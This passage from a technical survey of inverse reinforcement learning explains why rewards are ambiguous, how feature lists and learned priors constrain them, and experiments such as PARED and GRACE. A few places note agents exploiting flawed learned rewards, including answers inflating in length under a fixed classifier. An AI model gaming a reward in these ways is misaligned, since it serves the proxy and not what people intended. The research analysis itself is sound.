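Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get them from the behaviour itself. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. What someone says about their own goals is useful evidence, but it is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that the person is honest and understands their own goals.

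One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, though he has been playing as if he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the winning hand. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If an observer could inspect Alice's decision procedure and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, the natural explanation would be that she wants the money. But the observer would still be assuming that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

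Shah and colleagues tested some normative assumptions in simulation. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, then searched for rewards that made the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough on its own, because maximising a reward and minimising its opposite produce the same behaviour in every task. One version of the method therefore added tasks whose rewards the observer knew. Another started with a network trained to plan almost optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

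The tasks were 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The table gives results for an optimal demonstrator. "Reward earned" is the true reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. "Actions predicted" is the accuracy on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Perfect accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good.

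| Planner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, started as near-optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best but inferred almost worthless rewards. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve types of demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which type it had observed. The exact planner showed the reverse pattern. An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted actions would choose the worst reward.

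The other demonstrators included shortsighted and overconfident ones, with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise. But a fixed planner can do much worse than a learned one if it assumes the wrong kind of planning. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, for example, the exact planner earned only 8.7%. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it earned 72%, compared with 90% for the network that used known rewards and 86% for the one that started near-optimal.

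### When attention is unknown

The same problem arises in comparisons between two options, which developers use to train language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption, that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward, with

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought. The multiplier β measures attention, and the default η covers habits, order effects and whatever catches the eye. An even split of votes could mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw which is hard to notice.

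Here η and β take the place of the planner. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any set of choice probabilities, because η can make up the difference in each pair. This resembles the planner that ignores its reward, except that the defaults now explain the choices. Without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair still fit if attention can vary between pairs.

Xing concludes that neither more comparisons nor a Bayesian prior over rewards can fix this alone. As in Bayesian IRL, the data could not correct the prior's choice. The simplest choice would be equal attention and no defaults, which gives the Bradley–Terry model again. In Xing's example, three items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the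 fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A.

Enough data would at least reveal a problem in this example, because giving each item a single score cannot produce those three percentages. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compared answers from 32 language models. The inconsistencies accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise, and this difference was large enough to reject any single scale of quality at the 1% level. Xing notes that differences between prompts and voters could also explain the result. Some distortions leave no inconsistency, however. If everyone has the same slight preference for familiar formats, the model fits perfectly and includes that preference in the reward.

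Response times may provide evidence that choices don't. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. A slow response can therefore help distinguish a close comparison from an easy one. To infer rewards from response times, however, the observer still needs a model of how they depend on attention.

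### With the planner fixed

Most IRL methods assume a particular planner, which is a strong normative assumption. Assuming that the expert maximises total reward rules out planners that minimise or ignore reward. But the reward that gives 1 for each observed action still fits, because repeating those actions also maximises it in the long run. For a soft-optimal expert, the equivalent reward is log π(a|s).

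Whether a simplicity prior rejects this reward depends on the description language. If the language has the planner and a model of the environment as built-in functions, a program only slightly longer than the intended goal can plan for that goal and reward each action in the plan. Without those functions, the program has to build them or list the expert's actions in every state. Both options are long in a large environment, so a goal such as "get to the airport" has a clearly shorter description. Shaping also usually makes a reward longer, because the program must describe the potential.

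Some rewards still tie because their descriptions are equally short, as with "Y is good" and "X is bad". In the previous section's grid of 100 cells, "this cell is good" is only a few symbols shorter than "every other cell is bad", so description length barely favours it.

A short rule can also be wrong when the observer learns from the correct rewards. Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rewards in a grid where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The network apparently learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule doesn't need to mention the agent, and it worked in training because the block disappeared from view when the agent covered it. When the researchers removed the block from the image, the network still predicted a reward close to 1. They point out that an agent trained on this reward would seek out any object that removed the goal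 blocks.

Description length solves the vase problem from the previous section if the language has a word for "vase". A rule that gives a penalty of 1 for each vase is shorter than one that gives a penalty of 4.10 for one particular cell, because the second rule has to specify both the number and the cell. In a language with only pixels or grid coordinates, the first rule would also have to define a vase, so the rule for one cell could be shorter.

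## Hand-designed features

How short a goal's description is depends on the words available. An engineer can fix the vocabulary in advance by listing features, which are measured properties such as "is in the right lane" or "distance to the car ahead", and allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of them:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a)

Here φ is the list of d features and w is the list of their weights. The demonstrations then have to determine only d numbers, instead of one for every state and action. However, any reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise that probability.

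### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach a program to drive. They could drive well themselves but didn't trust themselves to write down how much each aspect of good driving matters. Their method relies on the discounted feature totals of a policy, μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return of π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert without knowing w. The algorithm works as follows:

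1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The output is a random mixture of the collected policies, and the mixture's average totals come close to the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 as training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner's attempts so far. The weights describe how those attempts still differ from the expert's behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng say they need not be the expert's own weights.

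The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a good match grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. On a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, the learner came close to the expert's return after a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's actions took far more.

In a highway simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, and the learned policies imitated every style. In two of the styles, the car was in collision 6% of the time. In the first, the driver swerved back onto the road to hit cars, and in the second, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored traffic. The weights on collisions were 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second, so here the features were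 enough to distinguish hitting cars on purpose from ignoring them, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state, but the constant of proportionality can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can make the learner's return 2 lower than the expert's.

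Many policies can share the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) chooses the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those whose expected feature totals match the expert's. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. Fitting means adjusting w until the model's expected totals equal the expert's. The paper mainly applied the method to 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers. Because the weights applied to properties such as road type and number of lanes, the model could also score roads that no driver in the data had used.

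### When a list leaves only one answer

In the two-state example, consider three lists with one feature each.

| Feature | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch | Weight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the expert's usual action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Is in Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |
| Presses switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

For each of the first two features, only one weight reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. The third feature cannot reproduce it at any weight, because it gives X and Y the same value. The agent therefore switches equally often in both, whereas the expert switches 80% of the time in X and 20% in Y.

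The third feature would still pass a feature-matching test. Over a long record, the expert presses switch on 32% of steps, and a soft-optimal agent with a weight of −0.75 on this feature does the same. But that agent spends only half its time in Y, compared with the expert's 80%. If "Y is good" is the true reward, the agent collects 1.39 per step instead of 2.22. Comparing action probabilities in each state reveals the error, because the model predicts 32% switching in X. This comparison can't distinguish the first two features from each other.

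Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether a list of features leaves only one reward that fits a soft-optimal expert's behaviour. It does if no non-zero weighted sum of the features is potential shaping. This is because two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by potential shaping, and if both are weighted sums of the features, so is their difference.

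The features "takes the usual action" and "is in Y" each pass this test alone but fail it together. Adding 2.77 to the weight on being in Y and subtracting 1.39 from the weight on the usual action is a shaping. A weight of 1.39 on the usual action alone therefore fits as well as a weight of 2.77 on being in Y alone, and so does every mixture of the two. Using both features brings the ambiguity back, and a prior or penalty has to settle it. A list with one feature for each state always fails, because its weights can add the same reward to every state.

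Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tried both kinds of list on a 36-cell grid where the expert also had to limit its time in two blocks of cells. For such experts, the test must also rule out combinations of features that imitate the limits. A list of 20 features, one for each cell on the edge, passed the test, while a list of 36, one for every cell, failed. With the limits in place, both learned rewards reproduced the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. Without them, the total error in how the agent divided its time among states and actions stayed near zero for the short list but rose to 0.021 for the long one, on a scale from 0 to 2.

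In another test with the long list, bounding the sum of the weights' absolute values gave rewards much closer to the true ones than bounding the sum of their squares. This is expected when only two cells have a non-zero reward.

A list of features can pass the test and still give the wrong reward. A policy with two states and two actions has only two independent numbers, so any two features that pass will fit every soft-optimal expert. For example, the list "presses switch" and "stays in X" passes, and it fits the usual expert perfectly with weights of −0.92 and −1.85. Those weights describe someone who dislikes switching and dislikes staying in X even more. In the 36-cell grid, a policy has 108 independent numbers, and twenty features can fit only a small part of the possible behaviour, so a close fit is evidence for the list.

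The test also requires the dynamics, which engineers often have to estimate. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar test for several experts and warns that tiny errors in the estimates can change the result. In the two-state example, suppose an engineer wrongly estimates that switching from X works only 99% of the time. The list with "takes the usual action" and "is in Y" then passes, and the fit puts a weight of 1.39 on the usual action and zero on being in Y. Any error that lets the list pass, however small, has the same effect, because rewarding the usual action fits the behaviour under any dynamics, while the fit of "is in Y" depends on estimating them correctly.

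### Right features, wrong weights

Some features differ in meaning but have nearly the same values in the demonstrations. If a vase stands on a laptop throughout training, for example, the data determine only the sum of the weights on "distance to the laptop" and "distance to the vase". A prior or penalty then sets how that sum is split, and there is no reason to expect the split to be right when someone moves the vase.

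Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator can also distort the weights, even when the list of features is complete. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging after failing to notice the cheaper packet. An observer who assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

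They simulated a similar mistake on a grid where the true reward was a weighted sum of lava, reaching a goal and time spent. The observer's list included all three features. The demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava, but the observer assumed that the demonstrator had also considered a route that avoided lava and ended elsewhere. Planning with the weights the observer inferred reduced the return by 0.67, when the goal was worth 2. In their random tests, most such mistakes did no harm, with a median loss of zero, but a few caused very large losses.

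### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. If none of the robot's hand-designed features involves the laptop, a standard reward update will attribute the push to another feature, such as height above the table. Robotics researchers therefore looked for ways to detect when a feature is missing.

One way is to find the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, the extra effort was probably about something not on the list. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the robot's confidence in its features as

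β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. When β is low, the robot should not trust its list.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot request feature traces when its confidence was low. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Each state in the trace should then have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of average length, 39 states, therefore supplies 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list and returns to interpreting the original push.

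They tested the method on a real seven-joint robot arm in three tasks. In each task, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. They compared the method with deep IRL, which received the same two features and learned the rest of the reward from full demonstrations. Across 10,000 test positions, the rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward than deep IRL's at every amount of data. Their error fell as traces were added, while deep IRL's error showed no such trend with up to ten demonstrations.

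In a simulated version, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Rewards built on them also beat deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights.

This is good evidence that asking about features directly is efficient. It is weaker evidence that people can complete a robot's list of features in practice, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. The researchers also had to choose either positions or orientations as the inputs for each feature, because spurious correlations made it hard to learn from both.

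A longer version of the paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), starts with an empty list of features. People teach every feature through traces and then demonstrate the task. This method beat deep IRL in most cases, but its advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

Adding a feature after every unexplained push makes the list grow, which gives features more opportunities to coincide. Lourenço and colleagues therefore try to distinguish a missing feature from a learned one that no longer works because an object has moved. The robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the object stood during training, then recalculates its confidence. If an existing feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature to the object's new position. Otherwise it requests a new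 one.

In their example, someone had moved a laptop, and the laptop feature was zero along both the planned and corrected paths, which ran near its new position. After the shift, the feature totalled 20.13 along the planned path and 18.6 along the corrected one, so the push could be explained as avoiding the laptop. The vase feature stayed at zero. The example demonstrates the diagnosis on one simulated arm but doesn't measure how often it is right. The diagnosis assumes that each push concerns a single feature, and Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell a faulty feature list from a faulty model of the person.

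### Eight features for a language model

Later work has applied the same restriction to text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) introduced PARED, which learns a reward for a language model from example answers, using a short list of features that the developer chooses. The list in the paper has eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five automatically extracted topics, and length.

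A logistic classifier learns to separate the example answers from the model's own, using the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is one of the examples. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started, and the classifier is refitted as the model changes. This procedure is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it uses a probabilistic classifier instead of looking for the widest margin.

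The main task was to answer the same questions differently for adults and for children. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 example answers, and the models being trained were much smaller. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with the original's, and the table gives the percentage it preferred, excluding ties. Supervised training here means learning to reproduce the example answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
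|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Supervised training, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Supervised training, then the average of the two scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved both models after supervised training, so the examples contained something useful that imitation had not captured. With only 500 examples, PARED alone reached 64.6% on Qwen, against 57.9% for supervised training. The last row tests whether learning the weights matters by using the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly and ignoring the other six features. Learned weights did better for Qwen and worse for Gemma. When training started from the original Qwen model, the two methods tied at about 72%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the scores themselves, which contain another model's judgement of what makes a good answer.

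The clearest advantage of the short list was that it helped the researchers diagnose a training failure. In one run they fitted the classifier once and left it fixed. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the classifier came to rate the model's answers as more expert-like than the real examples. This happened because length had large positive coefficients for both audiences. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Removing length from the list worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed classifier.

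Wiliński and colleagues state that this restriction prevents PARED from recovering any behaviour in the examples that the features don't capture. Two answers with the same eight values receive the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. The reward also reflects how the model differs from the examples only at the time the classifier is fitted. If the model matched the examples on every feature, square and product, the refitted classifier would have zero weights and the reward would be constant. The weights can help a developer find a fault in training, but they aren't a stable account of what whoever wrote the examples wanted.

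### Who writes the list

The case for hand-designed features is strongest when people know what matters but not how much. Writing "distance to the car ahead" is easier than deciding how many metres are worth a lane change, and demonstrations are a good way to settle such trade-offs. A reviewer can also read a list of 15 features and notice that one is missing, which nobody can do with the parameters of a neural network.

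The argument against hand-designing features is that it shifts the hard part of specifying a reward to whoever writes the list. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to name every relevant feature in advance for most real tasks. Including everything that might matter is risky, because longer lists need more demonstrations and are more likely to fail the uniqueness test. Methods that find features by minimising rank, or have a language model propose them, save labour, but someone still has to judge the result. Feature names can also mislead. "Helpfulness" in PARED's list looks transparent, but it measures whatever the scoring model responds to.

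How much this matters depends on whether the data reveal the omission. The methods above can often detect a missing feature that affected the expert's choices, because the model fits those choices poorly, but they cannot detect one that never varied in the demonstrations. For example, Abbeel and Ng's description of good driving includes staying far from pedestrians, but their simulator's features cover only lanes and cars. Demonstrations on a motorway without pedestrians would never reveal the omission. Adding the feature would not be enough either, because it would always be zero in those demonstrations and the prior alone would determine its weight.

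## Priors learned from other tasks and from pretrained models

A record of city driving can show how much a driver cares about pedestrians, but a motorway record can't. If the driver's reward gives pedestrians the same weight on both roads, a learner could infer that weight from the city record and use it on the motorway. Some methods generalise this idea by learning the prior from earlier tasks, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Others take it from a language model, whose training text contains a great deal about what people usually want.

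### A starting point learned from related tasks

Meta-learning means training on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to IRL with a method called MandRIL. The reward is a neural network that takes images as input, and earlier tasks determine the network's initial weights. Training repeats four steps:

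1. Pick a batch of tasks and a few demonstrations of each.
2. For each task, start from the shared initial weights and adjust them slightly, using maximum entropy IRL, to make those demonstrations more probable.
3. Measure how probable the adjusted reward makes other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Change the initial weights in the direction that would have improved this measurement.

For a new task, the learner starts from the same weights and makes the same kind of adjustment. Results improve for up to 20 steps. Because so few steps can't move the weights far, the starting point acts like the mean of a prior. If the loss is quadratic, the result is exactly the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights. Xu and colleagues call this interpretation a coarse approximation for deep networks.

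One test used simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to a target or fetch an object and carry it to another room. The learner had 1,004 training tasks and saw five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed by the best policy for the learned reward.

| Starting point | Fetching, known houses | Walking, known houses | Fetching, new houses | Walking, new houses |
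|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| Random weights | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL, before seeing the new task | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The learned starting point added 8 to 10 percentage points on fetching and 1 to 3 on walking. Xu and colleagues report overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% against 65.4% in known houses and 82.6% against 76.5% in new ones, but these totals don't match its results on the two kinds of task. With the mix of tasks implied by the other methods' totals, MandRIL's overall rates would be about 72% and 80%, which roughly halves the overall gain.

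Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the training tasks at once, did worse than learning from scratch. MandRIL's benefit therefore came from choosing weights that adapt well, not merely from seeing more data. The benefit also shrank as demonstrations accumulated. In a second test, where the agent crossed a map towards one object while avoiding two others, learning from scratch caught up with MandRIL at 20 or more demonstrations.

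### Inferring the task from one demonstration

MandRIL requires demonstrations grouped by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement. Its method, PEMIRL, summarises each task in a short list of numbers, m, and learns a single reward function that takes m as an extra input.

During training, one network estimates m from an unlabelled demonstration. A policy acts on that estimate, while a classifier containing the reward is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The classifier comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. The reward could still ignore m, so Yu and colleagues add a term that favours rewards whose resulting behaviour reveals m. For a new task, the system infers m from one demonstration, then trains a new agent on the reward with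 m fixed.

To check whether the reward captured the goal, they changed the dynamics after the demonstration. In a maze, they moved a barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. In a simulated four-legged "ant", they shortened and disabled two legs. The table gives the average true return, where higher is better.

| Agent | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
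| New agent trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| New agent trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76 |
| PEMIRL's own policy, without retraining | −28.9 | −47 |

Retraining on PEMIRL's reward clearly beat reusing its policy. The comparison with AIRL is less informative, because Yu and colleagues trained AIRL on demonstrations of all the tasks without task labels, so it could only learn an average goal. Comparing PEMIRL with a separate AIRL reward for each new task would have shown how much the other tasks helped. The ant experiment also had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so PEMIRL had to recognise a direction rather than a new goal.

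PEMIRL's reward has the form r(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m), again taken from AIRL. This is a state-only reward plus a separate shaping term, which excludes rewards for particular actions before training starts. Yu and colleagues didn't test the method without this restriction, so some of its success under new dynamics may come from the hand-chosen form rather than from what the system learned from other tasks.

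### What demonstrations of other tasks cannot add

In the two-state world from the earlier sections, many experts might each favour Y to a different degree. The population might consist of people who value Y by various amounts and are indifferent to X, people who dislike X by the same amounts and are indifferent to Y, or people who care only about the moves themselves. With suitable amounts, all three populations produce the same mix of behaviour, so demonstrations from a thousand experts fit them equally well. By adding experts, we would learn how preferences for Y vary, but we would not narrow ν for any of them.

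A learned prior still favours some rewards in the feasible set over others, and which ones it favours depends on how the training rewards were selected. Suppose a learner infers each training expert's reward with the independent Gaussian prior from the section on Bayesian IRL. Each inferred reward is then the member of its feasible set closest to zero. If the learner fits a new Gaussian to these rewards and uses it as the prior for the next expert, that prior has zero variance along the feasible set. Under the original prior, the reward for staying in X had a standard deviation of 0.55 even with unlimited data. The learned prior reduces this to zero, although the demonstrations contained no information that would justify the reduction.

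A learner that kept the full posterior for every training task would avoid this false confidence, but it would learn no more about ν. Gradient-based methods such as MandRIL don't keep a posterior. Their training loss measures how well the adapted reward predicts behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

Tasks with different dynamics do add information. Suppose some of the experts live in a world where the two actions have swapped effects. Those who value Y would press "stay" in X 80% of the time, because it takes them to Y. Those who care about the actions themselves would still press "switch" 80% of the time. Records from both worlds can rule out one of these populations, provided people in the two worlds want the same kinds of things. That assumption is easier to defend for drivers in two cities than for two arbitrary groups. The records still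 can't distinguish valuing Y from disliking X. If the reward may also depend on the next state, it can contain shaping terms that cancel under any dynamics, but these don't affect planning.

### When some true rewards are known

Knowing part of the reward in the training tasks is more useful. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) divides a household robot's reward into two parts. The task reward specifies the goal, such as taking out the rubbish, and the paper assumes that engineers can write it. The common-sense reward covers how the robot should behave while pursuing that goal, such as handling fragile objects gently and closing cupboard doors. This part is the same for every task, and the robot learns it from demonstrations.

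The method trains a separate policy for each task with AIRL. The classifiers share one network for the common-sense reward, and each adds its own known task reward. In the experiments, a simulated robot arm performed tasks such as closing a drawer, and "common sense" meant either moving the gripper at a target speed of 0.8 or keeping the size of the motor commands near 3.

When trained on a single task, the arm learned to move at the right speed while the reward and the policy were training together. But when Glazer and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the finished reward, with the same task and target, it did not learn the behaviour. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

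This failure is worse than the ambiguity described in earlier sections. Any reward in the feasible set would make the expert's behaviour optimal in the original task, so a well-trained new agent should have reproduced that behaviour. Either the final reward was outside the feasible set or the new agent failed to optimise it. Glazer and colleagues point out that alternately training a reward and a policy does not guarantee that the final reward can train a policy on its own.

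Giving the arm several targets within one task helped with new targets, where retrained agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed. In other tasks they reached only 20% to 50%. Training on six different tasks produced a reward that also worked in a task the system had never seen:

| Agent in the unseen task | Speed (target 0.8) | Command size (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| True task and common-sense rewards | 0.81 | 2.95 |
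| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Multi-task AIRL, without dividing the reward | 0.11 | 1.30 |

The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size, and the agents still completed the task at least 98.9% of the time. The undivided version succeeded in only about two thirds of attempts, even though it had demonstrations of the test task. This is good evidence that training on varied tasks with known task rewards can produce a reusable reward. However, both common-sense rules concern quantities that are easy to measure and mean the same thing in every task. Fragile objects and cupboard doors come up in only some tasks, so learning about them would require training tasks that include them.

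If the full reward is known for every training task, the learner can treat reward inference as ordinary prediction. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviour and true reward, so that it maps observed behaviour directly to a reward for any state. The method needs no model of how people plan. They prove that the network's output approaches the posterior mean reward, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network trained to its optimum. The training set serves as the prior. If, among training experts who behaved like the usual two-state expert, 90% had the reward "Y is good" and the rest had "X is bad", the network would learn to return 2.50 for Y and −0.28 for X.

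The method worked even when the demonstrations were only gestures. A simulated arm reached towards a target without picking anything up, and the network inferred that the task was to move an object there. Agents trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for agents trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. On the grid benchmark by Shah and colleagues, the new method earned close to the maximum reward for every type of demonstrator, including the biased ones.

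These results depended on a lot of labelled data: 1,280 tasks for the arm, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. If the labelled states left out places that a new agent could reach, the network sometimes returned rewards there that the agent could exploit. The proof also assumes that new people and their goals come from the same distribution as the training examples. Researchers can generate such examples at will in a simulator, but for human goals someone would first have to determine the true rewards, a problem that Schwarzer and colleagues leave open.

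### Reward code from a language model

A pretrained language model can supply a prior without a collection of related tasks. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use one to write reward functions as Python programs. The name stands for "generating rewards as code", and the procedure is an evolutionary search:

1. The language model reads some expert and random trajectories and writes an initial set of reward programs.
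2. The search scores each program by how well it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others.
3. It picks programs at random, favouring high scores, and shows the language model their code along with states they misjudged. The model writes corrected versions.
4. The best programs survive, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations.
5. If necessary, an agent trains on the best reward. Its trajectories become new negative examples, and the search starts again.

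If two programs both separate the examples perfectly, they get the same score. The outcome then depends on which programs the language model happened to write, so its tendency to write some programs rather than others acts as the prior.

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, the search found programs that separated expert states from other states in held-out trajectories. This was easier than typical IRL in two ways. First, the programs could read the instruction. Second, because an episode ends on success, Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as an expert state, so the programs only had to detect success and not account for the steps leading to it.

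They then trained agents on the resulting rewards. The comparison method, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates.

| Levels | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 public levels, average | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| New: place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
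| New: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| New: sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One shared reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE's generated reward code could outperform the true reward because it often gives partial credit for getting closer to the goal, whereas the true reward gives credit only for success. On one level that involved opening a door in a given location, this raised success from 39% to 100%.

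On four simulated walking and hopping robots from the MuJoCo suite, GRACE with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B achieved 83% to 98% of the return that agents got from the true reward. It did better than GAIL on three of them, but GAIL with 200 demonstrations did better on the humanoid, which has the most measurements. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model struggles to reason about long lists of numbers. They also report training agents on three tasks from AndroidWorld, a phone simulator, with rewards learned from 8 to 12 human demonstrations per task. The negative examples came largely from other apps, so a program could have scored well mostly by recognising the clock app.

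The strongest argument for writing rewards as code is that people can read them. The reward for setting a phone timer gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 for the right time. A developer can see at once that the 100 doesn't depend on the timer running, and decide whether it should.

The published reward for the hopping robot includes a comment that contradicts the code. The reward gives 3 points per unit for positive values of feature 5, which is forward speed in the simulator's usual ordering, and this would explain why the robot learns to move forward. The comment describes a strong bonus when features 0 and 1 are negative, as they typically are for the expert, but the code penalizes negative values. It adds twice the negative value, and a later line subtracts another half point for each unit below zero. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward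 by 2.5 points, while +1 lowers it by only 2. The search kept the program because its total score was good. Anyone who works through the arithmetic can find the mistake, which would be much harder in a neural network, but someone who trusted the comments would misunderstand what the reward encourages.

Some programs also fit the examples but don't capture the task. On a level where the agent had to open two doors in a set order, the language model often wrote rewards that ignored the order. When the task was to sort balls into rooms, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that such errors are easy to correct with a relevant example of failure. That helps if someone notices the error, or if an agent happens to exploit it during training.

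### Features and relevance masks

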